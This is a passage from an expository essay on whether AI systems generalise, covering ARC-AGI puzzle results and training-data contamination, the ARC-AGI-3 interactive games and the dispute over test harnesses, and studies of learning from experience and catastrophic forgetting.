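Other systems refine a proposed rule without changing the model's weights. A language model writes the rule, often as a short program, and applies it to the example grids. If the results don't match the expected outputs, it revises the rule and tries again. ARC Prize (2025) reported that refinement software by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

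Refinement works well here because the examples provide a strict check. A grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so a short program that reproduces three such grids is almost certainly not doing so by luck. The program may still follow the wrong rule, because several rules can fit the examples but give different answers for the new grid. Most everyday problems don't have such a strict check.

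In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the contest's target of 85% was now mainly an engineering problem for AI systems. The results in December supported this judgment. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles and that all the winning solutions are open source. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, all running the same open-source language model, independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none of them decisive.

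The contest let these systems reason at length. Entrants had four graphics processors and twelve hours for 240 hidden puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) estimates that this allowed one open model about 62,000 tokens of reasoning for each grid.

### What the models already knew

Because the puzzles were hidden, the models should not have been able to recall the answers, but they may have known a lot about puzzles of this kind. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think's results, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention colours or ARC. In the published puzzles, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. A model that assigned the ten ARC colours to the ten numbers at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

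Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but they could not tell whether developers had included it on purpose or how much it helped. Many people have published ARC puzzles, solutions and programs since 2019, so training text taken from the web would probably include some of them anyway.

Chollet and colleagues argue that contamination can take away some of the value of even a hidden test, if its puzzles are too similar to the public ones. From these, a model can learn what sort of rules the puzzle-makers tend to use, for example that shapes often move until they hit something or that the odd one out often matters. As in Tenenbaum's number game, a learner that begins with the right candidate rules needs very few examples. This skill carries over to new puzzles of the same family but may be of little use elsewhere. The foundation responded with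 ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grid pairs with interactive games.

People also bring useful expectations to ARC puzzles, which is why the designers limited the rules to ideas that everyone acquires in childhood. People learn these ideas from ordinary life, but a model can also learn them from thousands of the puzzles.

### Systems that start with little or nothing

Some researchers avoid the problem by building small systems without pretraining them on web text, so the systems cannot be recalling solutions from that text.

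CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a neural network that starts with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on the puzzle it has to solve, without using any others. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description has to capture the rule. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights and improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a variant that does slightly better. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports training a small transformer in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

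Case and Danger's system AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural networks. It searches for a short program that accounts for the examples, repeatedly changing its best candidates. Hand-written routines that detect features such as objects and symmetries guide the search.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
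| CompressARC (76,000 weights) | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Simplified variant of that model | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| AlexNot (no neural network) | not given | 13.33% |
| 2026 contest model (76 million weights) | not given | 35.69% |

The last of these scores, which Faisal reports for a model trained from scratch, is higher than the 24.03% that won the 2025 contest, but the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. AlexNot's score amounts to 16 of the 120 public puzzles, and each puzzle cost a few thousandths of a cent. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the rules and the network must have solved partly different puzzles.

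Apart from CompressARC, these "from scratch" networks generally learn from hundreds of other ARC puzzles before or while they attempt the ones they are scored on. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) found that removing the earlier training especially harmed the Tiny Recursive Model, while VARC, another small network, remained competitive without it. AlexNot did not need such training, but its makers had written their own understanding of objects and symmetry into it, as ANALOGY's creator had done in the 1960s.

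These systems show that about a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can be solved without recalling text from the web, but not how the large models solve the rest. The gap between 35.69% and 91.25% could come from general knowledge, more reasoning about each puzzle or familiarity with ARC.

### When training carries over to a new setting

Zhang and colleagues could examine causes directly because they generated all the training data for their small models. Their program first created the structure of an arithmetic problem, a network of quantities and the sums that connect them, and then used a template to turn it into a story. This let the researchers change the story without changing the sums, or add sums while keeping the story. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses were unlikely to count.

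In one study, reinforcement learning helped models improve at problems set in a new story only if pretraining had included a few examples of that story. The models that failed had practised the same kinds of sums at every level of difficulty in the old story. A model that fails when a familiar problem is changed may therefore have too little experience of the new setting, rather than having memorised answers to the original problems.

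In the experiments on structure, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. To test whether a model could solve a problem at all, they gave it 128 attempts and counted one success as a pass. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will pass about 72% of the time.

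Further training on problems with 7 to 10 operations made the models more likely to be right at the first attempt, but did not increase the share of problems they could solve within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what pretraining had covered, did increase that share. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations. The models had not trained on any problems that long, so they must have been combining steps in new ways rather than recalling solutions.

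On school mathematics, which pretraining covers thoroughly, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing skills more reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that it extends those skills when the practice problems are slightly too hard for the model. This difference may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Adding a stage of training on similar material between pretraining and reinforcement learning raised performance on the hardest problems by a further 10.8% for the same amount of computation.

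### How irrelevant text becomes a shortcut

A model that reasons in writing has access to all its earlier steps, including many that are irrelevant to the current one. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether this harms learning. They compared an ordinary model, which reads everything written so far, with a recursive one, which solves each subproblem without the earlier text and passes back only the answer.

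One of their examples is to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each step. This gives 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that every training example had ended by adding 0. The final answer would then always equal the result just before it, which the ordinary model has access to. The rule "copy the last result" would fit all the training examples and is simpler than addition, but a model that had learned it would answer the original example with 6 instead of 7.

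The mathematics shows why an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Assume that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all its n examples, and that this rule takes k bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases from the same distribution is at most

(k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.7%. Allowing the learner to consider a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits, which raises the limit to under 0.9%. Using a very general model and letting the data choose the rule therefore normally does little harm. A shortcut of 20 bits has an even lower limit, about 0.2%, but the formula applies only while the cases come from the same distribution.

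The experiments supported this analysis. On familiar kinds of problem, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the ordinary model caught up. The ordinary model's accuracy collapsed when the chains of reasoning were only modestly longer than in training, while the recursive model remained accurate on much longer ones. Yang and colleagues also proved that an ordinary model can be perfect on complete chains of reasoning and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone.

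Zhang and colleagues' models did generalise to longer problems, although they too had access to all their earlier steps. Reinforcement learning on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range may explain the difference, because it penalises rules that fail on longer problems.

Hiding earlier text is only a partial remedy. It works only when a problem can be divided into subproblems whose answers depend on nothing outside them. It also wouldn't remove the irrelevant remark about Oliver's small kiwis, because that remark is part of the problem itself. A model can learn to ignore such remarks only if its training includes problems in which they are misleading.

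### A test that would separate recall from generalisation

Recall of stored answers can't explain the success of current models. The winning systems in the ARC contest solved most of the hidden puzzles, which had new rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could still make long plans when every name was a random string. The sharp drops of 2024 reflected an early stage of the models, not a permanent limit of the technology. It is still unclear how much the models depend on knowing the type of problem, since ARC's hidden puzzles come from the same family as its public ones.

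An inexpensive way to test this would be to change the format of the ARC puzzles while keeping their hidden rules. The grids could use unfamiliar symbols instead of numbers, or hexagonal cells, or a text could describe the objects one by one. Researchers would need to run each version several times to avoid mistaking random errors for sensitivity to the format. People would also have to try each version, because some would be harder for everyone. If a model fell from 90% to 60% and people fell from 80% to 75%, the new format's general difficulty would account for 5 points of the model's drop, and the other 25 would suggest that the model relied on the familiar format.

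Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because the model might just be bad at reading hexagons. The decisive experiment would apply Zhang and colleagues' method to a large model. Developers would train two copies in the same way, except that they would remove all ARC-like puzzles from one copy's training data, and then test both on the same hidden puzzles. The difference in scores would measure how much familiarity with such puzzles had contributed.

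## Whether AI can find the goal and plan in an unfamiliar environment

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples, and the task is always to complete a grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has no examples or written rules. It is a set of 135 small games, and players have to find out by playing how each one works and how to win. This makes it a fairly direct test of the four abilities the foundation thought AI lacked: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

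### The games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. A game may use only some of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play occasionally solves it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

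Players have to work out what the keys do, which shapes matter and how to finish a level. Cultural knowledge helps little, because the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also replaced the games' names with four-character codes, since a name might give away the goal. AI systems get a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but they are not told what winning involves.

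The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. One of their checks compared the programs needed to solve two games. Suppose two games each take 100 lines of code to solve. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both, the games were probably too similar. This check is easy to pass, because only nearly identical games would fail it.

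A stronger safeguard is that official scores come from hidden games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work in different ways. The foundation uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models over the internet and the other 55 for its annual contest, in which programs run offline.

### Scoring by moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs in a game they have never seen. Experiments and mistakes cost moves, but thinking is free, and so is running code that does not affect the game. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and an AI system takes a moves, its score for that level is

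(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. For example, if the baseline is 20 moves and the system takes 25, it scores (20/25)² = 64%. If it takes 40, it scores 25%. The foundation stops a system that has used five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is 4%.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64% on the fourth and 25% on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

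(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 47%.

A system that completes the first five of the six levels but misses the last can score at most 15/21, or 71%, even if it is faster than people on the early levels. The final score is the average over all games.

The score therefore differs from the share of games won. A system that won every game but took twice as many moves as the baseline on every level would score 25%.

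### The human 100%

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. It paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It included a game only if at least two people independently completed every level the first time they saw it.

This standard is less demanding than "100%" suggests. If only one person in five could solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten would do so is

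1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%,

so the game would more likely than not be included.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Across the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

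The baseline for a level comes only from the people who completed it. At first it was the second-lowest number of moves. But in one level, matching that number could depend on a lucky early choice, so the foundation switched to the median in April 2026. When four or five people complete a level, the baseline is now the third-lowest number of moves. To score 100%, an AI system has to complete every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical person who completed that level, and there may have been only two such people for a hard final level.

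This makes the baseline harder to match than the average tester's performance, but the payment scheme probably made it easier to match. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game and earned $5 for solving it, however many moves they used. They could often save time by pressing a key to see what it did instead of thinking first. AI systems, however, score higher if they think first to save moves.

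### Scores from March to December 2026

In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and explored as many possibilities as it could. Language models scored much lower on the full set of games, released in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%.

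Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in the games, even though it had solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems than a specialised planning program. Those problems stated the rules and the goal, so its poor result in the games had to involve something other than an inability to plan.

Scores rose quickly from July, but they depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward the notes the model keeps. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations.

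| Model | Month listed, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal's account of the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the figure must come from the adapter because it is so far above the standard score.

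Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which acknowledged having made the same comparison, pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for less than two months.

A model could do well on the earlier puzzles and still do poorly in the games. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but at 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness could explain part of this gap, but inferring a rule from examples seems to be a separate skill from discovering one by acting.

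A developer could raise its model's score by training it on many similar games, and the foundation can't easily tell from outside whether this has happened. Hidden games could also leak when the foundation tests a commercial model over the internet. Such leaks can't explain the contest results, however, because the contest uses different games and the programs run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and an agent by Frieder reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's agent ran an open-source model on one graphics processor for nine hours, so scoring well above the March results does not require the largest commercial models.

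### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the best description of how a model plays these games. It examines recordings of the model's games and the notes it carried forward. Astra kept track of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans using a compact shorthand it invented.

One game, s5i5, contains coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate. In its notes, Astra recorded what each control did, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the coordinates of the control that rotates a part. It also recorded the current state, including the level, the direction of a rotating part and the lengths of the mechanisms. Astra could then write a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours, and only had to look up the control for each step to carry it out.

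These notes contain much of what the parcel robot needed to plan: a current state, a model of what each action does, and a sequence of actions. But engineers could give the robot its model and goal, while Astra had to work them out from changes in the grid.

Astra's shorthand also left out irrelevant details, as LeCun thinks a useful world model should. In another game, a note replaced a grid of 4,096 cells with one short line recording the turn, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The notes are only a partial record of how Astra played, however, because the foundation could not see the model's private reasoning.

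The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. One of the games was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra began with a program for finding routes, then wrote another for the rules of combat and a third for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

That last program helps with the robot that keeps pushing a door it has to pull, because a failed prediction means that one of the rules is wrong. Frieder's agent works similarly. It tests ideas about a game's rules with a few moves at a time and writes down which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. It can still use these notes after its context window fills up. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

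With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. The foundation found that once leading models understood how a game worked, they usually played about as efficiently as people or better. It had expected that even an AI system able to solve the games would need much more exploration than people.

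Astra needed fewer moves but cost much more per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July because the model had done well in other games. Its researchers looked at the model's attempts and found that the foundation's harness discarded its private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

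The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 grids could fit. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 moves. On a level that long, the model would lose the record of its first moves before finishing.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning between moves and, instead of deleting old messages, used "compaction", in which the model continues from a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that the original test was misleading about the model because OpenAI's own products use the changed settings.

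The foundation used the same simple harness for every model to make models from different developers easier to compare and to prevent developers from building their own understanding of the games into the harness. One harness of that kind, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

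OpenAI's settings were not made specifically for the benchmark, and Chollet accepted this in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings "that are available to all API users", provided that developers clearly report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons between developers less fair. The foundation began reporting results from both harnesses with GPT-6 Astra.

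Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. As TNW notes, the model did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

Astra did better on the standard harness with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with it set to low (17.5%). One possible explanation is that the model did more of its thinking in its visible replies when private reasoning was off. According to the prompt published in March, a model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so this thinking would have been kept, unlike private reasoning.

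A more elaborate harness can raise the same model's score further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against past moves and plan inside it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games, without any change to its weights. But when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result. Schema also prescribes how the model investigates the games, whereas OpenAI's two settings only help the model remember what it has done.

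### Which condition is closer to a person's?

The human testers had nowhere to write notes, but they could remember why they made their last move and carry a half-formed idea into the next one without deciding to save it. A model that loses its private reasoning after every move is more like a person with severe amnesia who has to rely on a notebook. The provider adapter is therefore closer to the human testers' conditions in the way that matters most for these games.

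The test conditions for models and people do not match exactly. The adapter may preserve reasoning more completely than human memory would, and the standard harness lets a model keep written coordinates that a person would have to remember. With either harness, models also receive the grid as text, while people see a picture, so a model may find it easy to read a position but hard to recognise a shape.

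The harness that lets an AI system remember its reasoning is suited to testing whether the system can do what the human testers did. The standard harness also tests whether the system can decide what to write down for later. This skill matters in practice too, because no system can keep every detail of a job that lasts for weeks.

Models differ considerably in this skill. Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon's score fell by 48 percentage points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Fable 5.2's by 16 or 17. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 with the adapter but lower on the standard harness, so which of them is better at unfamiliar games depends on the harness.

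### Were planning and goal-setting the missing parts?

The view that AI lacked a few particular abilities has held up fairly well. In March, leading models could write long plans when given the rules and the goal, but they made almost no progress when they had to discover these themselves. By September, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, could do both, and the best score in unfamiliar games had risen from almost nothing to the human baseline. The foundation had listed the four abilities the games required before any model had mastered them.

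The list did not include memory, but an inability to remember caused some of the apparent failures to explore or plan. Restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's memory nearly tripled its score on the public games, to 38.3%. Memory was not the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra, with similar settings, scored 99.9% on harder games.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that planning requires a separate module, as in LeCun's design, because Astra is a general-purpose model that used its notes and programs as its world model. The evidence is limited, since models behind OpenAI's interface may use tools that the foundation cannot see.

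A single score can't show how good a model is at each of the four abilities. Researchers could learn more by telling some players the goal, others what the controls do, and others nothing. If knowing the goal saved a model many more moves than it saved people, that would suggest that the model was still weak at finding the goal. The same comparison for the controls would test exploration and modelling.

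Goal-setting in ARC-AGI-3 is also narrower than the term suggests. The designers chose a goal for each game, the prompt includes an instruction to win, and models can tell they have found the right way to do so when a level ends. The player has to infer the designers' goal from clues, as in the example of the blue square at the edge of the board. It never has to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing, choose between conflicting goals, or invent a goal as the people in Davidson and colleagues' study did.

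ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a single trial shows what it does there. If a working key had an effect only half the time, a player would have to see a key fail seven times in a row, instead of once, before the chance of a working key producing such a run fell below 1%.

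Mistakes are also easy to recover from. Some games have an undo key, and human testers could restart a level whenever they liked. An agent that can try again needs less of the caution that Chowdhury and colleagues built into their planner. The games don't advance until the player acts, so a model can take any amount of time to choose a move without its situation getting worse.

Most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 take people only a few minutes. Players can use what they learn on one level in the next, but the designers tried to make each game different from all the others. The benchmark therefore tests how quickly a system can understand something new, and gives it little opportunity to improve through long experience.

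## Whether AI learns from experience as people do

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience while a system is in use, which requires improving over many attempts. A person who solves an unfamiliar game once will usually play it better the next day and still know how it works a month later. An AI system could match people in the short, unrelated games of ARC-AGI-3 and still begin each job with nothing learned from earlier ones.

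### Exploring without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models learn about a new environment. Its test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. Players explored a world without a goal and could reset it at any time. They then had to choose which of six options completed a partly hidden picture, spot when a rule changed, or make part of the grid match a given arrangement.

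The 517 people outscored all five models on every type of task. The models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B) date from 2025 and are now several generations old.

The scoring also favoured people. About 20 people tried each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their results as the "human" score because online participants vary in effort. On a problem with no partial credit, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. If each person had a 40% chance of solving such a problem, the human score would be full marks about 95% of the time. A model with the same chance would get full marks only 40% of the time, because each model had one run.

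The differences in how people and models explored don't depend on this choice. Resetting and waiting to see what happened each made up 12.5% of the different actions people tried. Together they made up less than 7% for every model, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. Models also tended to stick to the rules they had inferred, even when the test contradicted those rules. Warrier and colleagues did not test whether more resets would have helped.

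Newer models are much better at discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 discovery games, all solved by at least one person on the first attempt. *Schema* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won between 11 and 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness, depending on how much it reasoned. With the Schema harness, it won between 19 and 21.

### Improving over repeated attempts

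Li, Qiu and colleagues tested learning across attempts in *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026). They wrote 20 text games with rules that nobody could guess from general knowledge. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. AI agents and students played each game five or ten times, with 21 to 30 students per game. In most of the games, the best possible score is 100.

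| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses for coding agents. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any agent. But the top row combines the best score in each game from more than 20 students, whereas an agent's best score is an average over three runs. The stronger agents improved about twice as much as the average student.

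The students varied their actions more from one attempt to the next than the agents did. Successive attempts had a similarity of 0.54 for the top three students in each game and 0.66 for agents running Opus 5 with six different ways of handling memory. After a drop in score, these students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

That last difference is weak evidence, because it comes from 13 of 39 drops for the students and 52 of 238 for the agents. Even if the drops were all independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Li and colleagues also selected the students by their highest score, which favours people who set new records.

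Agents did better when a game required long, exact sequences of steps or precise calculation. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, one agent wrote programs to find rules that fitted its observations and check that no others did. The students were not allowed to use code. One of the two best players in this game ran 40 tests on the first attempt and none on the fifth.

In half the games, the characters or objects changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. This made little difference to Opus 5, which improved by 3.5 points per attempt in these games and 4.1 in the others. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. Some agents retained what had worked without identifying why it worked. In a game about a king's tastes, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position.

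People seemed to do better in a study of more familiar kinds of game. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) recorded 709 games by 32 people, who played either a small version of Othello, Four in a Row, or a game about trapping a cat. Beginners at Othello like to flip as many discs as they can, which often leaves them with worse moves later. With practice, 10 of the 11 Othello players chose better moves in critical positions.

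The researchers also collected 128 plays from each of four designs of self-improving agent. The agents improved unsteadily and often lost their gains. They wrote good advice in their notes, such as keeping one's options open, but then failed to follow it. Some agents still miscalculated where a piece would land.

Limited gains from experience may be partly due to the design of the learning system. Li and colleagues found that Opus 5 gained 9.4 points with EvoTest and 12.3 with ReasoningBank, but 21.3 with OpenCode, which let the model decide when to review earlier results or run a calculation.

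### Players in a brain scanner

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared what happens inside people and models as they learn. They used recordings of 32 people who had each played six of 12 unfamiliar video games in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen in the brain. Coloured squares stood for the objects in the games so that their appearance gave no clues. Eight Qwen and DeepSeek models played the same games from text descriptions, with some general hints about games of this type.

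The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. After that, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route, including detours they had identified as unnecessary in their reasoning. This tendency was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it does not seem to be a permanent limit.

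People solved 75% of levels and the models between 11% and 65%, but under different conditions. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, while a model had to win twice in a row to advance, so a model that got stuck never reached the later levels.

Botos and colleagues compared internal states by showing the models the people's games and using the models' internal activity to predict the people's brain activity. The predictions were roughly ten times better than those from reinforcement learning systems trained on the games themselves, but still modest, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas for the strongest models.

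Removing 90% of the history hardly affected the predictions, so the match reflects how people and models represent the current state of the game. It is not evidence that they learn or plan in the same way.

### Where a model can store experience

Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so a model that gets better at a game during use has to store what it learned in at least one of three other places.

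| Place | What it holds | What remains when the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The exact text of recent events, and the model's reasoning if the harness keeps it | Nothing, unless the harness saves it |
| Outside notes | Full records, summaries, rules or programs | Whatever was written down, if the model finds and reads it again |
| Weights | The effects of further training | Changed behaviour, with nothing to look up, but possibly at the cost of older knowledge |

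In Li and colleagues' results, two models did much better when the harness kept the full record of their earlier attempts. With that record, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points and Opus 5 gained 11.4. When the harness deleted everything between attempts, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Opus 5 lost 5.1.

Summaries can be worse than full records because they may turn a guess into a rule. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of advanced gems, which failed. Its instructions for later attempts then ruled out all such combinations. An agent with the full record could have seen how little evidence there was for this rule.

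Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, studied storage in the weights. They tracked 69 rules in 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, such as a certain tile rotating whatever lands on it. An exposure is one occasion when a rule takes effect. Copying the previous picture would predict 98.8% of cells correctly, so they scored predictions only for the cells that each rule changed.

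A small model with 35 million weights had already trained on other games. It predicted each new picture in recordings of people playing, then updated its weights. It reached 70% average accuracy on half the rules within 36 exposures, and on 62% of the rules within 100. Only one rule in five took ten exposures or fewer.

| Version of the model | Share of rules that reached 70% |
|---|---|
| Trained on other games, then updated after every move | 69% |
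| Updated after every move, with no earlier training | 24% |
| Trained on other games, with a running memory in place of updates | 14% |
| Trained on other games, then left unchanged | 4% |

Fast learning required both earlier training and new experience. A model with no earlier training can need enormous amounts of practice. In *PlayTrain* (2026), reinforcement learning from scratch matched the average of 20 people in six of eight games, but only after a million steps in one game and 81 million in another.

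Within 100 exposures, Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model that learned from its context window, reached the 70% mark on fewer than half as many rules as Onoda and colleagues' model. GPT-6 Astra has matched people in similar hidden games using its context and notes, so this result does not show that weight updates are necessary. Nobody asked people to make the same predictions, so it is unclear how many exposures a person would need.

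### Forgetting

Training a network on something new can damage what it already knows, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. As an invented example, suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and answers the input (x, y) with

ax + by.

Suppose a model outputs ax + by for the input (x, y). With a = b = 1, it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). It now has to learn that the answer for (1, 0) is 3. Training on that example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, since b is multiplied by zero. The new answer is right, but the old one has become 3 + 1 = 4. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would get both right, and training on the two examples together would find them. Many methods therefore mix old examples with new ones, as Onoda and colleagues did.

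O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small language model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training repeated a single statement of each fact, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. It answered 46% correctly when the training used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and consequences.

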